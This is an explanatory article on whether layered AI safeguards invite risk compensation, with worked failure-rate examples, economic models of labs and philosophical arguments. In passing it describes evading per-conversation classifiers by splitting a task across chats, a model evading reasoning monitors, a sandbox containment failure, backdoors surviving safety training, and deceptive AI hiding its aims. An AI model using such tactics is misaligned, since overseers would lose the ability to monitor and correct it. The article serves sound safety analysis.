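# Risk compensation and false confidence from layered AI safeguards

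## Layered safeguards and how people respond to them

Layered safeguards, or defense in depth, are multiple protective measures arranged so that one can catch what another misses. The practice is standard in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and AI developers now apply it to their models. Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they are, or feel, better protected. Critics of current AI safety practice argue that layered safeguards encourage this tendency. Once a model has many safeguards, they say, developers release more capable systems, reviewers look less carefully, and everyone involved assumes that somebody else is responsible. Even on a small scale, these habits would make the extra layers somewhat less effective than they appear, and on a large enough scale they could leave the public worse off than with fewer layers.

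Developers stack safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a danger gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

### The layers around an AI system in 2026

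The research organization GovAI's August 2026 survey of developers' methods, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Evaluations inform the decision to release and the design of the other safeguards, but block nothing by themselves. Once a system is in use, the layers between a dangerous request and a harmful result are usually refusal training, safety classifiers, access control, monitoring, and human review.

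Refusal training changes the model itself. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they rate highly. Developers also write "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into complying with requests it would normally refuse, and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for other layers to handle. This gap is hard to close, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

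A safety classifier is a separate AI model that screens a system's inputs or outputs to catch dangerous exchanges that refusal training lets through. Some classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of its text, and OpenAI added such classifiers for GPT-5.6. An attacker can evade a classifier that checks each conversation separately by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asking them in different conversations. For Astra, OpenAI worked on safeguards that take several conversations into account.

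Access control limits who can use a model's dangerous abilities. Developers use it because a security engineer and an attacker may type exactly the same request, and the wording alone can't distinguish them. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and doesn't have the relevant safeguards. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

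Monitoring is used to find what the earlier layers missed, either during a task or afterward. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at Anthropic in which the model reviews its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request looks harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the results were compared with another AI model's, these figures don't account for harmful conversations that both models missed.

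Monitoring also covers AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to catch unauthorized actions. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends defense in depth to the laboratory, where the company contains models in "sandboxes", isolated computing environments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models.

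Human review is the last resort for cases that need context or judgment. Staff read the conversations that monitoring ranks as urgent. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may also have to review the action before the task continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human oversight is often impractical, for instance in a chat service with millions of users, and that people who supervise AI tend to trust it too much (automation bias).

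### A worked example with three checks

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If each layer misses a dangerous case with some probability, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of those probabilities.

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If each checker relaxes because the other two are there, and misses 20% instead, the three together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 in 1,000. That is eight times as many as three careful checks would miss, but still far fewer than the 100 in 1,000 that one careful check would miss. Each checker would have to miss about 46% of dangerous cases before the three together did no better than one check that misses 10%.

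The comparison changes if people also use the system more. Total harm depends on how many dangerous cases arise, what share of them gets through, and how much damage each failure does. The table uses a baseline of 10,000 dangerous cases and the assumption that this number grows in proportion to use.

| Situation | Dangerous cases | Share missed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | 10,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
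| Three checks that each miss 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Three checks that each miss 20% | 10,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 80 |
| Same relaxed checks, 5 times the use | 50,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 400 |
| Same relaxed checks, 12.5 times the use | 125,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

If use grows to 12.5 times its original level, layered safeguards no longer reduce total harm compared with a single check. Greater harm per failure also erodes this advantage, and the two effects multiply. For example, if use grows fivefold and a more capable model makes each failure 2.5 times as harmful, total harm returns to its original level, even though each use is far safer than before.

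In this example, use becomes riskier when there are more dangerous cases or each one can do more damage, as when a developer releases a stronger model or a customer gives it more delicate work. Scrutiny weakens when the miss rate at each check rises from 10% to 20%. Diffused responsibility is harder to see in the numbers because it affects whether a check happens at all. If the reviewers assume that the monitoring team handles a certain kind of alert, and the monitoring team assumes that the reviewers do, nobody reads those alerts. The third check then misses all of those cases, and their combined miss rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, even though the other two checks still miss only 10% each.

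### When layers fail together for technical reasons

All of this assumes that the checks fail independently, but real safeguards may not. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare two extremes. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together in 1 in 10 cases, and nine of them add nothing.

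Even a modest overlap in what the checks miss can make them much less effective together. Suppose that in the three-check example 2% of dangerous cases involve a trick that fools all three checks, and that each check still misses 10% overall. Together the checks now miss slightly more than 2%, about twenty times as many as independent checks would. With these numbers, the small shared blind spot raises the combined miss rate more than the slackening of all three checkers does.

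Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and seven ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. Their analysis was theoretical and mostly covered techniques for training models, so the result does not carry over directly to classifiers or human reviewers. They also cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

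Shared technical failures and human responses to safeguards can look alike, since in both cases several layers let the same thing through, but only the human responses depend on what people believe. Two classifiers trained on the same data will miss the same attack whether or not anyone knows that both exist, while a reviewer who relaxes because of a classifier must believe it is there. Developers can reduce shared technical failures by building layers on different methods and data. The remedies for a relaxed reviewer are audits, clear duties or less reassuring information.

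A layer can also weaken because the technology changes, even when people are as careful as before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model follows safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. It sometimes evaded the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to. Risk compensation caused neither the improvement in one layer nor the decline in the other. It would occur only if the better behavior reassured OpenAI's staff and they watched the model less closely as a result.

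### Terms for the human responses

Writers on safety use several overlapping terms for what people do, or believe, when they have protection.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected | A driver with new brakes follows the car ahead more closely |
| Moral hazard | Taking more risk because someone else bears part of the cost | A traveler with full insurance on a rental car leaves it in a tight street |
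| Moral licensing | Feeling freer to act badly after having done something good | A shopper who has just given to charity keeps the extra change that a cashier hands over by mistake |
| Social shirking | Reduced effort by one checker because other checkers exist | A proofreader skims a chapter that two colleagues will also read |
| Safety theater | Measures that make people feel safer without making them correspondingly safer | A guard has every visitor sign a book that nobody reads |
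| False confidence | Belief that a system is safer than it is | A family sleeps soundly under a smoke alarm with a dead battery |

Risk compensation can happen without any mistake. A driver may judge new brakes correctly and decide to give up some of the added safety to get home sooner. False confidence is a mistake by definition, and it can arise around a safeguard that works, if people think it works better than it does. Moral hazard depends on who bears the loss, so a company that sells an AI model might take less care because its customers bear part of it. In moral licensing, the good deed can be unrelated to the risk at hand, so a laboratory proud of its safety research might feel entitled to cut a corner somewhere else.

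Two older theories concern the size of people's response to safeguards. The Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, is risk compensation that follows safety regulation. Risk homeostasis is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's stronger claim that people adjust their behavior until they return to a target level of risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundant safeguards can backfire for several reasons, including social shirking.

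### Partial and full offsets

The offset is the share of a safety gain that riskier behavior takes away. In the worked example, going from one careful check to three should cut failures from 1,000 to 10, a gain of 990. If the checkers relax and nothing else changes, there are 80 failures, so the offset is 70 out of 990, or about 7%. If use also rises to five times its original level, the offset is 39%. It reaches 100% at 12.5 times the original use and exceeds 100% beyond that.

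If the offset is partial, a developer should keep the extra layers but expect less from them than the engineering figures suggest. If the offset is full, the layers don't reduce total harm. They may still be worth having because people get more use out of the system at the same total risk, but that depends on the value of the added use and on whether the people who benefit are the people in danger. Reducing harm would then require limits on use or on capability. Adding the safeguard increases harm only when the offset is more than full, and even then removing it helps only if people go back to their earlier caution.

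### What counts as evidence

To show that people are compensating for an AI safeguard, a researcher has to find a change in behavior that the safeguard caused. The behavior could be a decision to release a model, the time a reviewer spends on each case, or the kind of task a user hands over.

It is difficult to show that safeguards lead companies to release riskier models. In 2026 OpenAI added safeguards to Astra, its most capable model up to that time, and then released it. That sequence fits the critics' account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the company added safeguards because the model was more dangerous. *Path to Astra* gives the simpler account, and adds that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. A statement that a release was acceptable because of its safeguards is better evidence for the critics, since it gives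 the safeguards as a reason for the release. But it doesn't show what the company would have done without them, or whether the total risk went up or down.

Successful jailbreaks do not meet the standard either, because they reveal a hole in the layers but not whether anyone became less careful. A reviewer's failure to catch a dangerous case also falls short, unless that reviewer can be compared with a similar one who worked without the other layers. Automation bias comes closer because it concerns how much people trust a machine, but people can trust an AI system too much regardless of how many safeguards it has.

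An experiment could settle this for a particular workplace. A developer could tell a random half of its reviewers that a classifier had already screened their cases, give both groups the same cases, including the same planted dangerous ones, and count how many of those each group missed. If the informed group missed more, that would be social shirking, and the difference would show how much of the classifier's benefit was lost to it. If both groups missed the same number, the critics would have to look for the effect somewhere other than in how carefully reviewers work.

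## Economic models of why safer systems get used more dangerously

Economists can explain risk compensation without assuming that anyone is careless or mistaken. People take risks because they get something in return, such as a faster trip or a more useful product. A safeguard lets them get the same benefit at less risk, or more benefit at the same risk, and a sensible person may choose the second. Sam Peltzman made this argument about drivers in 1975, and the economist Philip Trammell built a similar, simple model of an AI lab in 2024. Neither argument can show how strongly people respond in practice, but both help explain what determines the size of the response.

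### Peltzman's price of risky driving

Peltzman thought of drivers as choosing between safety and "driving intensity", his term for speed, thrills and whatever else makes a trip quicker or more enjoyable but raises the chance of a crash. Safety equipment reduces the added risk that comes with intensity, so drivers tend to choose more of it, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman argued that regulation had made accidents less costly and so encouraged drivers to take more risks.

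LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, part of an online economics textbook, has a small model of the argument. Driving intensity equals the car's safety level multiplied by the accident risk that the driver accepts. The driver wants intensity but not risk, and tries to make intensity × (1 − risk) as large as possible. In a car with a safety level of 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The risks are unrealistically high to make the graphs readable.)

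Now suppose the safety level doubles. The driver can do better by raising intensity to 1, which leaves the risk at 50%. An engineer who expected people to drive as before would have predicted 25%. The offset is full because the driver uses all the extra safety to double the intensity.

Two effects cancel out here. Added intensity now reduces safety by less, so the driver is tempted to trade more safety for it (the substitution effect). The driver is also better off and can take some of the gain as extra safety (the income effect). They cancel exactly only because of the formula for the driver's preferences. With other preferences the risk could end up lower or higher, so the theory predicts that drivers will respond but not how much. Peltzman concluded from his own data that the offset was virtually complete. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he looks back on that work as "primitive"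 but says his critics dispute the size of the response, not the basic theory.

Some economic models predict that riskier behavior offsets only part of a safety improvement. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), describes models in which drivers mainly want to save time. Each driver picks the speed at which going slightly faster would no longer be worth the added danger. In a safer car that speed is higher, so a rational driver takes part of the improvement as saved time and the rest as safety. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, worked out when the offset exceeds the original safety gain. He found that greater risk aversion makes the offset larger relative to that gain, which is surprising because one might expect cautious people to compensate less.

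Evans doubted that drivers make such calculations. He found it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. This objection applies less to a company deciding whether to release a product, because companies normally do compare gains with risks. His other objection is that people can't respond to protection they don't notice. He knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. Drivers can feel better brakes and were likely to drive faster with them, but equipment that only makes crashes less deadly had little effect on behavior, probably because death seems so remote. If he is right, seat belts are a poor example of Peltzman's theory, though they are the best known.

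Whom a safeguard protects also matters. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (Traynor, 2003) presents a model in which people always compensate to some degree. In that model, measures that reduce a person's own loss in each accident increase the harm to others, while measures that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. By the same reasoning, a classifier that stops attacks on an AI system should be less worrying than a measure that only limits the developer's own losses when an attack succeeds.

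### Wilde's target level of risk

Gerald Wilde (1982) made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. In his theory, costs and benefits matter because they set this target level of risk. A safer car makes driving less dangerous without changing the target, so people drive less carefully until the risk is back where it was.

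Wilde's entry in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares risk compensation to a thermostat whose setting is the level of risk people accept. When people feel safer than they need to be, they take more risks, accidents increase, and the accidents eventually make people more careful. This feedback can take time, so a new safety measure may work for a while. The actual risk can stay different from the setting only if people consistently misjudge the danger. Otherwise, a lasting improvement requires lowering the setting, for example by rewarding workers for avoiding accidents.

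Wilde's prediction is about accidents per hour or per person, not per mile. If a better road halves accidents per mile but people respond by driving twice as far, each person is in as much danger as before. In the same way, heavier use of an AI system can cancel the benefit of making each request safer.

A lasting fall in accidents per hour or per person would refute the theory if it followed a measure that did not change the target level of risk. Evans thought crash data had refuted it long ago. US traffic deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and he argued that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could eliminate so large a difference. Wilde preferred to count accidents per person, and he saw no downward trend over the century after allowing for periods of high unemployment, which he thought lowered the target.

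That allowance is a weakness in the theory, because if a researcher can attribute any fall in accidents to a lower target, no accident figures can count against it. Evans complained that Wilde's supporters had revised the theory until it could no longer be tested. A fair test would have to measure the target separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain.

Peltzman's theory is harder to refute for a different reason. It predicts less, since it is compatible with partial, full and more than full offsets. Evidence against it would be drivers who notice a safety improvement and would gain from driving faster, but who drive as they did before or more carefully. Evans wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers expect if nobody alters their behavior. An f of −1 is a full offset, and an f below −1 is more than full. A positive f means that drivers become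 more careful, as they might if fastening a seat belt reminds them that crashes happen.

### One lab choosing how far to go

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applied reasoning like Peltzman's to a single AI lab. People outside the lab first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys it, or both. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. Trammell left out the lab's own safety work so he could study risk compensation separately from what economists call crowding out, in which outside safety work leads the lab to do less of its own.

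The chance of survival in the model is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. If the lab deploys nothing, C is 0 and survival is certain. More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. Only the ratio between them matters, so doubling both leaves the risk unchanged.

The lab's payoff is 0 in a catastrophe and C + k if everyone survives. Here k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximizes its expected payoff:

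exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the second one must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the lab's best choice is to deploy nothing. Otherwise, putting S − k into the survival formula gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)). When k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S grows.

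The table takes k = 1. The last two columns add a limit on capability, which the next part explains.

| Safety work S | Capability C, no limit | Survival P, no limit | Capability C, limit of 3 | Survival P, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With S = 1, AI is too dangerous to be worth deploying. With S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and accepts a 39% chance of catastrophe, because a 61% chance of a payoff of 2 is worth about 1.21 and deploying nothing is worth 1.

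Doubling the safety work again, to S = 4, would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, to 22%, if the lab had kept C at 1. But the lab responds by raising C to 3, which adds back 31 points and brings the chance to 53%. The offset is therefore nearly 180%.

When safety work S doubles, the lab triples its capability C because its payoff, C + k, includes a fixed amount k. The lab adds capability until the percentage gain in its payoff from a little more equals the percentage loss in the chance of survival. Doubling S halves that loss, so the lab keeps adding capability until its payoff has doubled. With k = 1, C must rise from 1 to 3 for the payoff to double from 2 to 4.

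The lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so someone who shared its values would not object to this outcome, but someone who cared only about survival would prefer that the second round of safety work had never happened.

### When there is little more to gain

The model so far assumes that the lab always benefits from more capability. Trammell considered this unrealistic, because extra capability costs money at any given time, and even a lab with no safety worries would stop somewhere. The simplest way to include this limit is to set a maximum value of C.

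Suppose the maximum capability is 3. The lab reaches it at S = 4, where the chance of survival is 0.47. After that, the lab can't compensate by deploying more capability, so further safety work has its full effect. The chance of survival is 0.74 at S = 10 and 0.90 at S = 30. Risk therefore rises until S = 4 and then falls. The chance of survival is 0.61 at S = 2 and doesn't return to that level until S = 6, which takes three times as much safety work, although the lab is then deploying three times as much capability.

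Trammell thought that air travel followed this pattern. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying safe enough to attract passengers, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly, however safe their planes are.

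The sharp turn at S = 4 comes from the simplification. Trammell expected that in reality even a lab close to its maximum would respond a little to better safety. But the response should be much weaker there than when safety worries keep the lab far below that maximum.

He illustrated the opposite case with heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol because its danger discourages most people from using it. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, many more people might take it, and it might eventually kill more people than alcohol does today.

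### Conditions for a more than full offset

In Trammell's model, the offset can be more than full only if k is positive, meaning that the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. This seemingly responsible preference leads the lab to deploy nothing when AI is very dangerous, so safety work can take it from no risk to a substantial one. If k is 0, the lab chooses C = S and the chance of survival is always 0.37, so the offset is full, as in the textbook model of driving. If k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, the offset is only partial. Such a lab takes greater risks at every level of safety work, but more safety work still makes it safer.

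Safety concerns must also be keeping the lab well below the capability it would otherwise choose. A lab already at its maximum can't compensate, whatever the value of k.

The type of safety work also matters. If the probability of survival is exp(−C/S), safety work (S) lowers the risk at every level of capability (C), and doubling S allows twice as much C at the same risk. Trammell compared this to a government that pays for better carrot farming because it wants people to eat more carrots. Cheaper carrots may lead people to buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. In his model, capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes, so this type of safety work is a way to get more capability, not more survival.

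The result doesn't depend on this exact formula. In the comments on the post, Trammell gave another, P = 1 − C²/S, under which a lab with k = 0 always has a two-thirds chance of survival. With a positive k, survival again becomes less likely as safety work increases. In both formulas, safety work helps more at higher levels of capability, at least over the range where the lab operates.

Developers and researchers could try to avoid this. Trammell recommended making moderately capable systems safer when labs would deploy them anyway, provided the work doesn't make far more dangerous systems much easier to deploy. He acknowledged other reasons to work on the most capable systems. Policymakers could also combine safety work with a limit on capability. In the example with k = 1, holding C at 1 while safety work rose from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78 instead of letting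 it fall to 0.47.

### Misjudged safety

In the basic model, the lab knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. False confidence can make the outcome much worse. Suppose the lab always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 1, a lab with accurate beliefs would not deploy, but this lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival drops from 1.00 to 0.37. At S = 2, the chance drops from 0.61 to 0.22.

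This kind of error raises the risk but doesn't change whether safety work increases or decreases it. If k is positive and the lab hasn't reached a maximum, more safety work still makes survival less likely, as it does for a lab with accurate beliefs.

A lab compensates more when it overestimates how much additional safety work achieves. Suppose a lab thinks that doubling its safety work makes its AI four times as safe. If it judges the risk correctly at S = 1, it will choose C = 3 at S = 2, where the chance of survival is 0.22, and C = 15 at S = 4, where the chance is about 0.02. A developer could make this mistake with layered safeguards by assuming that the layers fail independently.

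A lab that underestimates its safety improvements compensates less. Suppose it thinks safety work must quadruple to make the AI twice as safe. At S = 4 it will choose C = 1, and the chance of survival will be 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a lab that judged the improvement correctly. Trammell therefore favored safety work that achieves more than people think it does. A commenter on his post concluded that it is also worth telling people when a measure has achieved less than they believe.

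### Delays before behavior changes

Compensation takes time. In the example, the lab is still deploying C = 1 when safety work rises from 2 to 4, so the chance of survival is 0.78 until the lab builds something more capable. It falls to 0.47 only when C reaches 3. Safety work is therefore more valuable the longer the lab takes to reach that level, especially if people can use the time to make further improvements.

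The delay also makes compensation hard to measure. Trammell noted that drivers may take years to learn that cars have become safer, by seeing fewer injured friends or more advertisements for safety features, and that governments may take even longer to change speed limits. A study that ends soon after a safety measure is introduced could find no compensation even if a lot occurs later. For the same reason, if AI development doesn't speed up in the month after a paper comes out, a safety researcher can't conclude that the paper had no effect on it.

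But anyone who expects compensation and fails to find it can also use delay as an excuse. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance how long the response should take. For an AI lab, a reasonable period might be the time it takes to develop and release its next model.

### Whether labs are holding back

Trammell thought compensation might already have happened in AI. Training models on human ratings makes them more reliable, and he suggested that this may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But he presented his model as a way to think about the problem, and said he didn't know how large the effect was for AI.

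In the main reply to the post, a commenter argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are giving up a large part of what they could achieve because they are worried about safety. The commenter didn't think AI developers were doing this at the time, and thought they might never do it. If a lab is already going as fast as it can (at its maximum C in the model), better safety can't make it go faster, so safety work reduces risk in the ordinary way.

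Trammell largely agreed about the AI of 2024. Systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not holding labs back much. He expected this to change if developers became able to build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks. A lab would then have strong reasons both to go ahead and to hold back, so safety work could strongly affect its decision.

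Some restraint of this kind now exists. OpenAI has delayed Astra, and Anthropic has limited access to Claude Mythos 5. Both companies could deploy more if their safeguards improved, so the commenter's objection is weaker than it was in 2024. Still, the size of the offset depends on how much more a company would deploy if it had no safety concerns, and a delay or restricted release doesn't show that. Trammell's model also leaves out competition between labs, which he thought generally makes compensation a greater concern.

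The commenter accepted that safety work could backfire in a future where every lab was holding back, since earlier research might leave the labs less worried. But the commenter thought the greatest danger in that future would come from whichever lab most underestimated the risk and went ahead alone. Much technical safety work makes such a lab less likely by helping people agree on how large the risks are. Trammell welcomed this point. He had already named tests of what models can do as a way to correct a developer that underestimates the risk, and he said concern about compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on informing people in this way.

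## Arguments that AI safety work can raise the risk from AI

In Trammell's model, safety work backfires because a single lab responds to it by deploying more. Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Some philosophers argue that safeguards only postpone disaster until AI is powerful enough to make it worse. Policy researchers worry that developers will be tempted to release a partly safe system and put other people at risk. Game theorists worry that rivals will use safety improvements to race harder. None of these arguments rests on measurements, so their strength depends on their assumptions.

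### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because falling now would break a few bones, but falling from higher up could kill her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

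1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

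It follows that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The philosophers find this conclusion implausible too, and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't object to precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilizing doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

If AI advances at the same pace with or without safeguards, a safeguard that delays the first failure by five years means that a system five years more advanced will cause it. Risk compensation would make this worse by speeding up AI's advance. But the argument doesn't require anyone to become careless, so evidence that people don't compensate would not refute it.

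### Whether failure is certain

Optimists deny that failure is certain, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the longer the next one takes to come, the more powerful AI will be. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles to that. First, safeguards depend on "bottlenecks" that can fail, namely programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, which they call the "perfection barrier", while causing damage takes no precision. Third, AI could help with safety, but the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

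These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make failure certain, because the total chance of failure depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. The bullseye comparison suggests that risk won't fall that quickly, but it is only an analogy. Layered safeguards can also get around some bottlenecks, unless the layers all fail on the same cases.

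Cappelen and colleagues say that nobody can be sure AI will destroy humanity, because a superintelligent system might ignore people. This doesn't contradict their first premise, since a much weaker system could kill 10,000 people. But if safeguards prevented any such failure until AI became superintelligent, one might not follow even then, because the system might ignore people.

### Softening the fall

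Another reply is that AI will fail but people can try to limit the damage, which the paper calls mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues think the same obstacles apply, and that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. They also warn that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable, which can raise the average damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but if failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average is 125.

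They concede, however, that if the climber had handles to hold, she would be less likely to fall and could grab one to slow herself if she did. She might climb higher and still be safer. Some AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. For instance, limiting a dangerous model to a few trusted users reduces both the number of people who might misuse it and how widely it can do harm.

Other safety measures keep AI from becoming more powerful. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objected that the main measure under discussion was a pause in AI development. A pause that works would stop AI from gaining power, so the third premise is false for it.

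### Whether an early disaster prevents a later one

The paper's third group of replies, holism, takes into account more than the first failure. Some holists expect people to learn from a serious accident, and others think AI's benefits could outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, or that anyone can predict the benefits with confidence.

They have more trouble answering a counterexample of their own. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, since the town is now hit first, but you clearly should save it. The second premise fails here because a worse first disaster doesn't mean a worse outcome overall.

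They answer that an early AI disaster might prevent a later one, just as the loss of the village might lead the town to improve its security. They also suggest that apparent safety could attract investment and make the final catastrophe come sooner. They agree that the overall effect is complicated.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that without a safeguard, AI soon kills 10,000 people, and that the shock has probability *b* of preventing a later disaster that would kill 100,000. The safeguard prevents the early disaster for certain and the later one with probability *p*. Expected deaths are:

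- without the safeguard, 10,000 + (1 − *b*) × 100,000
- with the safeguard, (1 − *p*) × 100,000

The safeguard does more harm than good only if the early disaster's chance of preventing the later one (*b*) exceeds the safeguard's chance of preventing it (*p*) by more than 10 percentage points. For the climber, *b* is 100%, because her first fall ends the climb, and *p* is 0, because chalk can't save her. If *b* were 50%, a safeguard with a *p* of 40% would break even.

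### Published replies about warning shots

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) published the climber argument in *Philosophical Studies*. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a safeguard stopping a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But they note that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and that preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

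Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested a milder real case two years earlier, in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023). Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make its Bing chatbot (Sydney) behave better. They thought Microsoft's failure to do so might have been good for the world, because the episode made more people aware of the problem without causing much harm.

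In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely, but they doubt that it is ethical to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain future benefit. They also warn that AI companies could describe an accident as a fixable glitch, or that a deceptive AI might give no warning because it behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. In their *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to make political use of accidents that happen, not to cause them.

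Another critic, Svarc, argues that they haven't shown that very powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that their arguments give reasons to think alignment is less likely to succeed but don't prove that it will fail. Their original paper gives illustrative chances of human destruction from 1 in 10,000 to 66%, depending on the chance of success assigned to each of four ways of surviving. These figures don't directly test the climber paper's first premise, because destruction is much worse than what that paper calls "failure". They do show that the later argument doesn't assume destruction is certain.

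The follow-up paper also predicts risk compensation. It argues that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems are safe, so safety won't last. It says this has already happened with harmless systems. But developers have commercial reasons to improve their systems anyway, so continued progress doesn't show that safety caused it.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a problem that arises because a developer gets much of the profit from an AI system but bears only part of the harm if it causes a catastrophe. Even a selfish developer will hold back a very unsafe system, and releasing a very safe one is good for everyone. In between is a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to release it but too risky for society. This problem doesn't depend on certain failure or on warning shots.

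Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to society, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost the developer 50 and society 500. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 4%.

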